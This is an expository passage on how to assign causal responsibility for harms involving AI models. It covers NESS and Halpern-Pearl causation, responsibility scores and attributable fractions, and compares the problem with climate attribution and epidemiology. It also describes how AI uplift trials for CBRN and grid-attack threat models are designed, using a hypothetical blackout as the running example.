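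Preemption is also difficult, because the test gives the right answer only if the investigator describes each set in enough detail. This is easy in V2 because nobody ran B. Suppose instead that B's team had already planted malware timed to go off ten minutes after A's attack. The second attack seems to be fully in place, and it would have been enough to cause the harm.

In a similar case that Wright discussed, Bob poisons Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. The set of conditions sufficient for death by poison includes Mary drinking the tea, which never happened, so the poison is not a cause. Similarly, a cyberattack can bring down a grid only if it reaches the grid while the power is still on, and the second attack did not. Engineers would include this condition in any account of how an attack causes a blackout, whether or not there was a rival attack. That is a reply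 to a critic who could say that Wright added the condition because he already knew which attack had succeeded. Investigators need an accurate timeline before they can apply the test.

Stapleton proposed a simpler procedure, the "targeted but-for test". An investigator removes other factors one by one and then checks whether removing the candidate makes a difference. In V3, removing A's attack makes a difference once B's is gone, and in V4 it does once two others are gone. The test gives the wrong result in V2 because if the investigator removes A, the attackers switch to B, and removing B then prevents the blackout. B therefore qualifies as a cause even though it was an unused backup. Stapleton added a rule against removing a factor that had completely preempted another, but an investigator can follow that rule only after working out which factor preempted which.

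Wright admitted that jurors, judges and even law professors could not be expected to apply NESS in full. He suggested that a jury begin with the but-for test. If a factor fails that test, the jury would ask whether it was sufficient independently of the competing factors. If it fails again, the jury would ask whether it played any part in a sequence of events that actually ran through to the harm. V3 passes at the second step and V4 at the third.

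### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes an investigator's assumptions explicit as variables and equations. Each variable stands for something that could have gone differently, and in the grid case its value is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that affect it. To find out what would have happened, the investigator intervenes by setting a variable to a chosen value, ignoring its usual equation, and recalculating everything that depends on it.

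For V2, let *A* be 1 if model A helps with the attack, *B* be 1 if the attackers use model B, and *G* be 1 if there is a deadly blackout that winter. Two equations describe the case:

*B* = not *A*

*G* = *A* or *B*

In the actual events, *A* is 1, *B* is 0 and *G* is 1. Setting *A* to 0 applies the but-for test in equations. *B* changes to 1 and *G* remains 1, so A's help fails the test.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, used such models to build a more permissive definition of a cause. In the later "modified" version, which Beckers (2023) sets out in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, one or more events caused an outcome if they meet three conditions:

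1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. If the events had gone differently, and certain other variables had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened. The investigator chooses which variables to hold fixed, and may choose none.
3. No smaller group of those events meets condition 2.

In V2, the investigator can hold *B* at its actual value of 0, because the attackers did not use B. Setting *A* to 0 then makes *G* 0, so A's help is a cause. The use of B is not a cause, because it never happened and so fails condition 1.

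V3 has only the second equation, because the two teams act independently, and *A* and *B* are both 1. Setting *A* to 0 leaves *G* at 1, whether or not *B* is held at its actual value, so A's help is not a cause by itself. Setting both to 0 prevents the blackout, and neither change is enough alone, so the two together are a cause. Halpern also counts each member of such a pair as a cause. Condition 3 excludes the song because the pair already passes without it. In V4 the smallest groups that pass contain three models, and A belongs to several of them.

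Critics object that holding *B* at 0 in V2 means imagining that A refuses and the attackers leave B alone, although under the model's own equation they would have used it. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, quote Halpern conceding that a step of this kind is "sort of violating the way the world works". They prefer NESS, which uses only conditions that existed. The definition's defenders can answer that holding *B* fixed isolates the route that actually led to the harm. That seems a reasonable purpose, provided nobody mistakes the imagined world for a prediction of what the attackers would have done.

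Beckers raises a different problem with an example about a prisoner and two guns, which can be adapted to the grid. A first team prepares an attack with A's help but never launches it. A second team, using B, attacks only because the first has not. The modified definition makes A's help part of a cause of the blackout, even though A contributed only to the attack that never took place. If A had refused and the first team had launched anyway, its attack would have failed and the second team would not have attacked. Neither change alone would have prevented the blackout. Under NESS, A's help is not a cause, which is more sensible. It was a necessary element only of a set that included the first team's launch, which never happened.

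All these verdicts also depend on which variables the investigator includes. In the case of the unequal attacks, B's 20 megawatts do not count as a cause if the model records A's attack only as "on" or "off", because A's attack is then sufficient by itself. Wright's method counted them because it allowed a partial description of A's attack. Two competent investigators could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether B was a cause.

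### Counterfactual NESS

Wright distrusted structural equations, but Beckers showed that NESS can be written in them. In this version, if one event is a NESS cause of a second, and the second is a NESS cause of a third, then the first is a cause of the third. Investigators need such causal chains for AI models because a model's output usually affects the world through several further steps, but the chains also introduce a new error.

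The motivating example is standard in philosophy, and Halpern and Pearl also modeled it. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. NESS correctly makes Suzy's throw the cause. Now suppose Suzy does not throw. Her rock therefore does not hit the bottle, so Billy's rock hits it and breaks it. Every link in this chain passes the test, so Suzy's decision not to throw becomes a cause of the breakage.

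The same error would matter a good deal for AI developers, who could be counted as contributors to a harm because their safeguards worked. Suppose that in V2 model A refuses to help, and the attackers use B to black out the grid instead. The refusal led them to use B, and their use of B led to the blackout, so plain NESS counts the refusal as a cause of the 60 deaths.

Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition adds a condition to prevent this. The candidate must have led to the harm by some route, and there must be an alternative that would not have led to the harm by the same route or part of it. When A refuses, the route to the blackout runs through B. The alternative is that A helps, which leads to the blackout directly, with no step outside the refusal's route. The refusal therefore fails the condition and is not a cause.

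When A does help, its help leads directly to the blackout. If A had refused, the blackout would have happened only through B, a step that the actual route did not contain. A's help therefore passes the test and is a cause. Anything that passes the but-for test also passes this one, and so do the contributions in V3 and V4, without grouping them. Unlike the but-for test, this test requires only that the candidate made a difference to how the harm came about.

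A's help was at least part of a cause in all four variants under NESS, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and counterfactual NESS. An investigator would need to choose carefully between these definitions only in less common cases, such as a refusal that sent the attackers elsewhere or help with an attack that nobody launched.

### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish A in V1, where everything depended on it, from A in V4, where the attackers could have succeeded despite two failures. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a score that does in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause scores 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five people would have to change sides before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each supporter scores 1.

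A scores 1 in V1 because it was already decisive. In V3, A becomes decisive once B's attack is removed, so *k* is 1 and the score is 1/2. In V4, A becomes decisive once two of the other four models are removed, leaving A and two more, so *k* is 2 and the score is 1/3.

In V2, A's score depends on which variables the formula counts. Chockler and Halpern count only the variables that an investigator has to change from their actual values. The attackers did not use B, so keeping it unused adds nothing to the count, and A scores 1. A later formula counts every variable that the investigator holds fixed, and gives A 1/2. Choosing between the formulas means deciding whether A is fully responsible because nothing else operated, or less responsible because B was available as a backup.

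| Variant | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Modified Halpern-Pearl cause? | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1: no alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| V2: B in reserve | No | Yes | Yes | 1 or 1/2 |
| V3: two attacks at once | No | Yes | As one of a pair | 1/2 |
| V4: any three of five | No | Yes | As one of three | 1/3 |

The five scores in V4 add up to 5/3, so these scores are not shares of the harm, and a court could not use them directly to divide damages. Scores also fall as more contributors join, so a developer could lower its score simply by being one of many contributors. If ten models had each disabled one of ten substations, and three failures were still enough, each would score 1/8, although each had done exactly as much as in V4.

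The score also ignores what anyone knew. Beckers proposes measuring responsibility by the agent's beliefs, mainly by how much it expected its action to raise the probability of the outcome. In V3, a team that thought the other would probably back out would be more responsible than one that was sure the other would go ahead. This measure is better suited to judging blame, but it requires evidence about beliefs, which is especially hard to obtain for an AI model.

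### Audita: scoring failures in groups of AI agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) builds these ideas into software for working out which members of a group of AI agents and robots caused an accident. Other methods commonly give a log to a language model and ask it to name the agent responsible. On an existing benchmark, the best of these identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. They also name only one agent, so their answer is incomplete when two are responsible.

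In Audita, each agent signs every message it sends and cites the messages it is acting on, and the system stores the messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, the software handles preemption by discarding any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It grades the remaining commands with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and a version of the Chockler-Halpern score (the formula that gives 1/2 in V2). It then checks the result by rerunning the events without each supposed cause. Du and Chen prove that this matches NESS when the incident is "monotone", as it is in all their test scenarios. Audita's final report states separately whether each agent had a duty and breached it.

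The first test of Audita used teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, each with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers, and a verifier. The distance between the reported and correct responsibility scores was 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.159 for the version of Audita that never sees the right answers. In 95% to 98% of the analyzed failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a method that named only one would have missed the other.

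The other test used simulated accidents in a factory with several robots, based on patterns in 42 public accident records. Audita recovered the correct scores exactly. A method that removed one command at a time failed completely on accidents with two sufficient causes, for the same reason that the but-for test fails on V3. Audita assigned no blame in the 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. The language-model judges named a culprit in every one of them, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

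The perfect result shows that Audita computes its score correctly, because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with the same kind of score. It doesn't show whether that score is the right measure of responsibility. The results also depend heavily on the duties that someone assigns to each agent. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases.

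Audita would be of little use in the grid case. It assumes that the agents influence each other only through the recorded messages and that investigators can rerun the whole system exactly. A company could meet both conditions for robots in its own warehouse, but attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers will not sign their messages, and nobody can rerun their decisions.

### Causes of a harm that would have happened anyway

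Each of these repairs makes A's help a cause in V2, V3 and V4. In each of those variants, the 60 people, or about as many others, would have died without that help, and in V3 its absence would have saved no lives. A regulator therefore cannot use a finding that a model was a NESS cause to estimate how many lives the model's absence would have saved.

Courts also distinguish causing a harm from being liable for it. The *Kingston* court held the railroad liable but said it would not have been if the other fire had started naturally. By that reasoning, A's developer would be liable if B's team had also brought down the grid at the same moment, but not if a storm had, although A's part in the blackout would be identical. *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability* (Wright, 2022) defends a limit of this general kind and criticizes a draft Restatement on remedies for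 rejecting it. On this view, a defendant can owe nothing for a loss it caused, because the claimant would have been no better off without the wrong.

V4 is the most awkward variant for policy. All five models were causes, so a regulator would have grounds to investigate all five developers, but withdrawing just one model, whichever it was, would not have saved anyone.

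## Attributable fraction and the probability of necessity

All the tests so far require an investigator to work out what happened on a particular night and what would have happened otherwise. Often nobody can. The attackers in the grid case may have fled abroad, wiped their laptops or lied to the police. There may still be evidence about groups, such as how often similar attackers succeed with and without a model's help. Epidemiologists have long relied on such evidence, because a doctor examining a lung tumor usually cannot tell whether smoking caused it. Figures about groups can put limits on the probability that the harm needed model A, although they cannot show which of the four variants happened.

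### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

Suppose 8% of attackers who use model A manage to bring down a grid, and 2% of similar attackers manage it without A. Epidemiologists would call the use of A the exposure. If p1 is the risk with the exposure and p0 the risk without it, the relative risk is

RR = p1/p0

which is 4 here. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of their harms in excess of the number to expect without the exposure:

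(RR − 1)/RR = (p1 − p0)/p1

Of 100 teams using A, eight succeed. We would expect two to succeed without A, so six of the eight successes are excess, and the attributable fraction is 6/8, or 0.75.

The population version takes in everyone, exposed or not. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* traces the usual formula to Levin (1953). If *f* is the share of the population with the exposure, the fraction is

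*f*(RR − 1) / (1 + *f*(RR − 1))

Suppose there are 1,000 teams of attackers and 200 of them use A. Those 200 cause 16 blackouts, and the other 800 also cause 16. Without A, the 200 would have caused 4 blackouts at the other teams' rate, so 12 of their 16 blackouts, or 0.75, are due to A. The population fraction is 12 of all 32 blackouts, or 0.375. The families of people killed in an attack that used A would care about the 0.75, while a regulator who wants to know how much of the whole problem is due to A would care about the 0.375.

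Both figures assume that the two groups differ only in their use of A. If A's users also had more money, part of the gap would be due to the money, which epidemiologists call confounding. Levin's formula can still be wrong even when the relative risk has been corrected for confounding. It is safer to multiply the share of harms that involved the exposure (here 16 of 32) by the corrected attributable fraction.

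### The doubling-of-risk rule

If the attributable fraction is the probability that the exposure caused a given person's illness, a claimant needs a fraction above 0.5 to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", which requires a relative risk above 2. American judges adopted this rule in lawsuits over drugs, vaccines and toxic substances. An early statement of it is in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder in people who had received the swine flu vaccine.

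The rule spread partly through a reference manual on scientific evidence that the Federal Judicial Center publishes for judges. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a lawyer's collection of the case law, includes a breast-implant case in which the court cited the manual's 1994 edition for a threshold of 2.0. The court dismissed a relative risk of 1.24 as too close to 1 to take seriously. In *Young v. Memorial Hermann Hospital System* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk. British judges have not settled whether to adopt the rule. Members of the UK Supreme Court disagreed about it in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case, but did not have to decide the question.

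The rule gives all-or-nothing results. If 1,000 people fall ill after an exposure with a relative risk of 1.9, about 474 of the illnesses are excess cases, but if the claimants have no other evidence, none of them receives damages. With a relative risk of 2.1, all 1,000 receive damages, including about 476 who would have fallen ill anyway.

Regulators don't have to use the same threshold. In the *Agent Orange* litigation over a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, Judge Jack Weinstein explained in 1984 that an agency may restrict a substance even when the chance of harm to any one person is small. He said a court needs a probability above 50% before it makes one party pay for another's loss. By that reasoning, a relative risk of 1.5 could justify restrictions on model A but still be too low for the families to win damages.

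Evidence about the particular case can also override the group figure. If chat logs showed that the attackers had been stuck on one step for months until A solved it, a relative risk of 1.5 for attackers in general would matter much less.

### Greenland and Robins's objection

The doubling rule treats the attributable fraction as the probability of causation, but *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) argues that the two can be very different. It distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. Every excess case is etiologic, but a case is etiologic without being excess if the exposure brought forward an illness that would have occurred later in the period anyway.

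Their main example concerns soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation made each leukemia appear five years early, then without it only the last six people would have been free of the disease at 20 years. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 0.25, but the etiologic fraction is 1 because the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. If the radiation instead caused six leukemias outright and did not contribute to the other 18, both fractions are 0.25.

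In either scenario, a perfect comparison group would have 18 cases of leukemia without radiation. We could use it to calculate the excess fraction, but we could determine the etiologic fraction only if we also knew how radiation produces leukemia biologically.

Another of their examples challenges the threshold of 2. Suppose an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone exposed, and the death rate without it would be constant over time. The exposed group's death rate is then exactly twice the normal rate. A court that compared the two rates would find that the claimants fell just short of the threshold, even though the exposure shortened all their lives.

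V2 has the same structure as the first radiation story. If 100 attacks followed that pattern, with model B in reserve and a delay of one week, a study covering the whole winter would show no excess, so the excess fraction would be zero even though the etiologic fraction would be 1. In a study that stopped after three days, both would be 1. Greenland and Robins give the example of a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death even if the shell would have killed him ten seconds later.

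*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows when this gap is large. An exposure's causal role disappears from the statistics when the same people also acquire another complete set of causes. In the paper's example, the exposure needs one partner to cause the disease, and two other factors can together cause it without the exposure. If each of the three factors is present in 40% of people, 6.4% of the exposed have both complete sets. If the prevalence of one of the two other factors rises to 60%, that share rises to 9.6%. By the same reasoning, the excess fraction for model A will fall as capable alternatives spread, even if attackers use A as before.

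The objection is strongest where the legal test is whether a factor contributed to a harm, because a relative risk below 2 is poor evidence that it did not. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* accepts the objection and concludes that proof requires a relative risk above 2 only under biological assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for important diseases. The objection is weaker where the test is necessity, because the excess fraction is the right measure of how many people would have survived the winter without A.

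### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity (PN), which applies the but-for test to a single case. PN is the probability that a harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. Data on groups rarely determine its exact value, but Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* how far such data can narrow it down.

Suppose again that A's users and the comparison group are alike, so that there is no confounding. Every team of attackers belongs to one of four types:

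| Type of team | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | Succeeds | Fails |
| Capable | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Hindered | Fails | Succeeds |
| Hopeless | Fails | Fails |

Nobody can observe a team's type, because each team either uses A or does not. But p1 is the share of helped and capable teams together, and p0 is the share of capable and hindered teams. Subtracting one from the other gives

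p1 − p0 = helped − hindered

The hindered share cannot be negative, so the helped share is at least p1 − p0. It is also no more than p1, because every helped team succeeds with A, and no more than 1 − p0, because every helped team fails without A. PN is the helped share divided by p1, the share that succeeds with A. Its bounds are therefore

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

With success rates of 8% and 2%, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The upper bound is 1, because 0.98/0.08 is greater than 1. A court could therefore find that a successful attack by a team using A would probably have failed without A.

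When success is common without the model, the bounds can support the opposite finding. Suppose 90% of teams succeed with A and 70% succeed without it. At least 20 teams in 100 are of the helped type, and no more than 30 can be, because only 30 fail without A. PN therefore lies between 20/90 and 30/90, or 0.22 and 0.33, and the court could find that the attack would probably have succeeded without A.

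The lower bound on PN is the attributable fraction, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5. As Tian and Pearl note, this makes the doubling rule a conservative reading of "more likely than not". PN can still exceed 0.5 when the relative risk is below 2. If 3% of teams succeed with A and 2% without it, PN could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. It would be 1 if, in every 100 teams with A, three succeeded only because of A and two others failed only because of it.

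Monotonicity, the assumption that the exposure never prevents the harm, rules out that possibility because it means there are no hindered teams. PN then equals the lower bound exactly, so it is 0.75 and 0.22 in the examples. The assumption is reasonable for many poisons but doubtful for AI models. A model may give an attacker faulty code that sets off an alarm, or its developer may notice the conversation and call the police, when the attacker might have succeeded by working alone from a manual. It's therefore safer to report the whole range.

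The bounds above treat a harm as either happening or not. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes with several grades, so it could distinguish a ten-minute outage from a deadly blackout.

### People who choose their own exposure

Experiments remove confounding by assigning the exposure at random. For example, a trial that randomly assigns access to an AI model could supply p1 and p0. But the result describes people in general, and those who choose an exposure themselves may respond to it differently.

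Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a drug. Mr. A chose to take the drug and died. In a randomized experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The attributable fraction is only 0.125, and the manufacturer says this clears the drug. But a survey covered 2,000 patients who, like Mr. A, made their own choice. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

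The experiment shows that if none of the 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 28 of them would have died. In the survey, 28 people who did not take the drug died, which accounts for all of those deaths. So none of the people who took the drug would have died without it, and the drug killed both of the users who died. Their PN is 1, eight times the figure from the experiment alone. The numbers are contrived so that the most seriously ill patients all avoid the drug, and a real study would have sampling error, but the method is general.

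Attackers choose their own tools, so a trial on a mixed group of experts and beginners could misstate how often model A's actual users needed it. The trial could understate this if experts prefer their own software and mostly beginners turn to A, or overstate it if experts adopt A first because it saves them time. To find out which, a developer would need records of real misuse as well as trial results.

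### More attempts as well as more successes

A model can also persuade people to attempt something they would otherwise have thought too difficult. Suppose that without A, attackers make 100 attempts on power grids in a year and 2% succeed, causing two blackouts. With A, they make 150 attempts and 4% succeed, causing six. Four of the six are excess, so the attributable fraction is 0.67.

An analyst who compared only the success rates would get 1 − 2/4, or 0.5, and would attribute three of the six blackouts to A, which is one too few. At the old success rate, one of the 50 additional attempts would have succeeded, so the analyst would count that blackout among those that would have happened anyway, even though nobody would have made the attempt without A.

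In this example, the choice of measure would decide a lawsuit under the doubling rule. The success rates give a relative risk of exactly 2, and the rule requires more than 2, while the number of blackouts has tripled. Most trials of AI assistance can measure only success rates, because the organizers tell everyone to attempt the task. Evidence about the number of attempts has to come from other sources, such as police records or the developer's logs. Neither of these will include attackers who gave up before doing anything illegal.

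### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Attributable fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%, because one case can have several causes that were each necessary. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe a disease as the product of component causes that act together, much as conditions do in the NESS test. Removing any necessary component would have prevented the case, so the whole case can be attributed to each one. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses the common mistake of treating the fractions as shares that add up to 100%. Some writers on breast cancer, for example, took the finding that the major risk factors account for about 25% of cases to mean that the causes of the other 75% are unknown.

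Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%. In V1 the deaths needed both A and the cold, so the fraction is 100% for each and the total is 200%. The same can happen in less extreme cases. Suppose attackers use A against a power grid with an unrepaired security flaw, and the chance of a blackout is 10%. With only one of these factors the chance would be 2%, and with neither it would be 1%. Taking away A would remove 80% of the risk, and so would repairing the flaw, but doing both would remove only 90%. A developer who says that the flaw accounts for 80% of the risk is right, but would be wrong to conclude that A accounts for only 20%.

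Redundant causes produce the opposite error. Each attack in V3 has an attributable fraction of zero, so the total is zero too.

Statisticians have devised ways to make the fractions add up to the combined fraction. *Biostatistics and epidemiology* (Benichou, 2007) describes sequential fractions, which are calculated by removing the factors one after another and crediting each with the further reduction in risk. In the example, A is credited with 80% if it is removed first and 10% if it is removed second. Averaging over both orders gives A and the flaw 45% each, for a total of 90%. That average could help a court or an insurer divide a bill, but it does not describe the effect of any actual decision, because a regulator who withdrew A and left the flaw alone would remove 80% of the risk.

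### Climate attribution as a precedent

Climate scientists apply the same arithmetic to disasters too rare for anyone to compare thousands of cases. They run a climate model many times with human emissions and many times without them, and count how often an event such as a heat wave occurs in each set of runs. With p1 and p0 as those two frequencies, they define the fraction of attributable risk as

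FAR = 1 − p0/p1

This is the attributable fraction under another name. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) showed that it equals the probability of necessity if there is no confounding and the emissions never prevent the event. They defended both assumptions for most climate questions. The modelers set the emissions, so nothing in the simulated climate influences emissions, and it is hard to see how added greenhouse gases would prevent a heat wave that would otherwise have occurred.

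Hannart and colleagues use the example of the 2003 European heat wave, when the average summer temperature was more than 1.6°C above normal. They took the probability of such a summer in any year to be 1 in 125 with human emissions and 1 in 1,250 without them, which gives a PN of 1 − 0.0008/0.008, or 0.9. They chose these figures for illustration from wide ranges, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 with emissions and 1 in 350 to 1 in 2,500 without. If they had chosen 1 in 100 and 1 in 350, PN would have been 0.71.

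They also calculated the probability of sufficiency, PS. This is the probability that an event that did not occur, in a world without the cause, would have occurred if the cause had been present. Under the same assumptions,

PS = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

The probability of sufficiency for the 2003 heat wave is only 0.0072. Emissions were very probably necessary for the heat wave, but they were far from enough to guarantee one that year. Hannart and colleagues compare this with someone who fires a gun in an apparently deserted public place and hits a stranger a kilometer away. The shot was necessary for the injury, but almost any such shot would have missed.

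They argue that courts looking back should care about PN. A planner looking ahead needs PS to estimate the harm from leaving the cause in place, and PN to estimate the benefit of removing it. With success rates of 8% and 2%, model A has a PN of at least 0.75 and, assuming monotonicity, a PS of about 0.06. A developer could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that A would turn very few failed attacks into successful ones, and later have to concede that a particular blackout probably would not have happened without A.

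The result also depends on how the scientists define the event. If the event is at least one such heat wave in 200 years and the yearly probabilities stay constant, p1 rises to about 80%, p0 rises to about 15%, and PN and PS are both about 0.8. Hannart and colleagues admit that constant probabilities are unrealistic, because the climate changed over those 200 years, and that a better calculation would lower PS in particular.

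Severity has a similar effect. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, found that defining an event by a higher threshold raises the probability of necessity and lowers the probability of sufficiency, because extreme events are especially rare in the world without emissions. Attackers often break into computer systems without AI, so a model's PN for "a break-in" may be low. Its PN for "a blackout that kills more than 50 people" could be much higher, but only if AI raises the probability of such blackouts by a larger factor than it raises the probability of break-ins, and nobody has measured that.

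The science behind these estimates has matured. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) summarizes a US scientific body's assessment, in which confidence is highest for findings about extreme heat and cold. It is lowest for findings about events with short records and about small, local events such as tornadoes, which global models simulate badly. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that scientists have concluded the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave would have been nearly impossible without warming, so in the formula p0 is close to zero and PN is close to 1.

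Litigants are now disputing how strong this is as evidence. Officials in Boulder County, Colorado, sued oil companies in 2018 over the local effects of global warming. The US Supreme Court heard arguments in the case, *Suncor v. Boulder*, on October 5, 2026. The main issue was whether federal law blocks such claims, but the two sides also disputed causation in written arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Climate Science Under Political Attack Reaches US Supreme Court* (2026). Suncor and ExxonMobil argued that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere "cannot be unmixed and traced to their sources". An environmental group replied that established science does show those causal links. The Breakthrough Institute, a research nonprofit, objected that if one emitter's gas could be linked to a particular injury, anyone hurt by the weather could sue any emitter anywhere.

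A FAR calculated for all human emissions does not resolve that objection, because it removes every emitter from the comparison world. Without one company's emissions, the same heat wave would probably have been slightly cooler. AI developers could make the same argument. A study comparing attackers with and without AI measures the combined effect of all models, but a victim suing the developer of model A has to address the possibility that the attacker would have used model B instead.

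The Federal Judicial Center's science manual helped spread the doubling rule. Claims Journal reports that, under pressure from Republican officials, the Center removed a chapter on climate research from the manual's latest edition.

Two days after the Boulder argument, Australia's High Court ruled against the coal company MACH Energy. Merner (2026) calls the decision a landmark in *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability*. Merner works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on the issue. The Australian case was about permission to expand a mine, so nobody had to prove that past emissions had caused a particular loss.

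### What AI lacks by comparison

Weather stations have recorded more than a century of heat waves, including those that harmed nobody, but no comparable record exists for attacks on power grids. Companies keep some attacks secret, failed ones may go unnoticed, and investigators often do not know whether the attackers used a model. Catastrophic harms are also few, so estimates of relative risk are very imprecise. Suppose there were five deadly grid attacks in the ten years before capable AI models and three in the two years after. The yearly rate has tripled, which gives an attributable fraction of 0.67. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 15, so the data are compatible with no effect.

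Climate scientists also have too few extreme events, so they use simulations based on physical laws, which they can check against a lot of ordinary weather. But they typically have only 10 to 100 runs per experiment. For events too rare to appear in that many runs, they have to assume how quickly the probability falls as the event becomes more extreme. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) examines how much that assumption matters.

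Nobody has a comparable model of a world without AI. Such a model would have to predict which attackers would have given up, which would have hired an expert, and how well operators would have defended the grid without AI tools of their own. The assumption that AI never prevents the harm also fails if operators use AI to find and repair flaws, because this prevents some blackouts that would have happened without AI. The attributable fraction for AI as a whole could then be negative.

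In AI misuse, the exposure changes over time. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and a soldier's dose of radiation stays the same after the test. Tian and Pearl warn that their bounds can guide future decisions only if the underlying process does not change between the study and the decision. They consider this assumption reasonable for machines and patients, but less so for economies, where people react to new events and to each other. AI misuse is much more like an economy, because developers update their models and filters, attackers learn new methods, and the free alternatives improve.

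Suppose a careful study in the spring finds success rates of 8% with A and 2% without it, which gives an attributable fraction of 0.75. By winter, an update to A has raised the first rate to 12%, and better open-weight models have raised the second to 9%. The fraction has fallen to 0.25, even though A has become more dangerous. A court that used the spring study to decide a case about a winter attack would find that the deaths probably would not have happened without A, but the winter figures would not support that finding.

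## What uplift studies measure

The attributable fraction and the bounds on the probability of necessity both require two success rates, one with a model and one without it. Uplift studies can supply these rates. Researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use an AI model, and compare the results. Marginal uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the baseline alone, which is usually the ordinary internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify how a study works, exactly what quantity it estimates, or even whether the AI helped.

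### How a trial works

A trial starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what resources they have and what they would need to do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For three of the four, the threat model describes a lone attacker with $7,500 who wants to cause at least 100 casualties, and participants received about a page on this person's life and motives.

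The researchers then recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about. For most threats, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject but excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. They reasoned that beginners could not act on a model's advice and that experts could manage without it. A trial for the grid case might recruit people who had taken a course in computer networks but had never worked in security. Researchers could infer little from its results about a team of professional hackers.

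A trial needs random assignment to remove confounding. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The other group could use the internet and the leading models of three companies. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models before the assignment.

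Researchers can't ask volunteers to black out a city, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe substitute for part of the real task. Volunteers might write a plan, answer difficult questions or do harmless laboratory work.

Graders should not know which arm produced the results they score. Hong's team mixed the samples from both arms before grading them. In Gupta's study, staff removed any phrase that revealed whether the writer had used a model, and each plan then received four to six expert ratings.

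Finally, researchers compare the arms, usually by a difference in success rates or a relative risk. They usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Many also report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

### Trials from 2023 to 2026

Participants in the early trials wrote plans. In an exercise by the research institute RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using language models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues recount that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. That figure is not the probability that the models were useless, and an exercise with only 15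 teams could have missed a large effect.

OpenAI's early trial, published in January 2024, tested the combination of GPT-4 and the web with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Such corrections are standard because comparing enough outcomes will produce some large differences by chance. They also make real effects easier to miss, which is a serious drawback when the effect is help with a mass killing.

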